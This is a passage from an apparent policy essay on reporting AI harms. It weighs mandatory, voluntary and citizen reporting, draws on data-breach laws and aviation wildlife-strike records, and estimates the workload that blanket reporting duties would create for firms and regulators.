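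A legal duty to report can bring in reports from firms that wouldn't volunteer them. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. But the wording matters, because some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key.

In 2024 Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A mix could help because a supplier may hide a serious harm unless the law requires a report, while a patient may know about a harm the supplier never saw. Voluntary reports can add near misses that the law doesn't require anyone to report.

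Records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife show how several sources can be combined. An estimated 91% of these collisions reach the US aviation regulator's records, whereas a typical study finds that about 6% of adverse drug reactions are reported. Most collision reports come through one main system, but at least ten other sources contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. However, a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a biased CV score.

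Wider reporting duties could also produce too many weak reports. Suppose the law made all 4,000 firms report every suspected AI error, and each sent five reports a year. At half an hour per report, each firm would spend two and a half hours a year, plus the time needed to learn the rules. The authority would have a bigger problem, because it would receive 20,000 reports about one product and need about three full-time staff to read them at 15 minutes each. If 200 of the reports described real harm, that would be one in every 100, and an urgent case could wait for months.

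Wei and Heim give the same warning about low thresholds, but add that vague ones let companies avoid reporting. One answer is to require reports only of serious harm and make all others voluntary. Another is to accept a brief first report, as the EU AI Act does. Software could also group reports by product and type of error, since language models are good at turning free text into structured records. But the software might put the first report of a new danger in the wrong group, so staff would still need to check a sample.

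The objection is convincing against requiring every small firm to report every AI error. It is much weaker against a reporting duty for suppliers combined with a short voluntary form for their customers, because suppliers already have the logs and usually have more technical staff.
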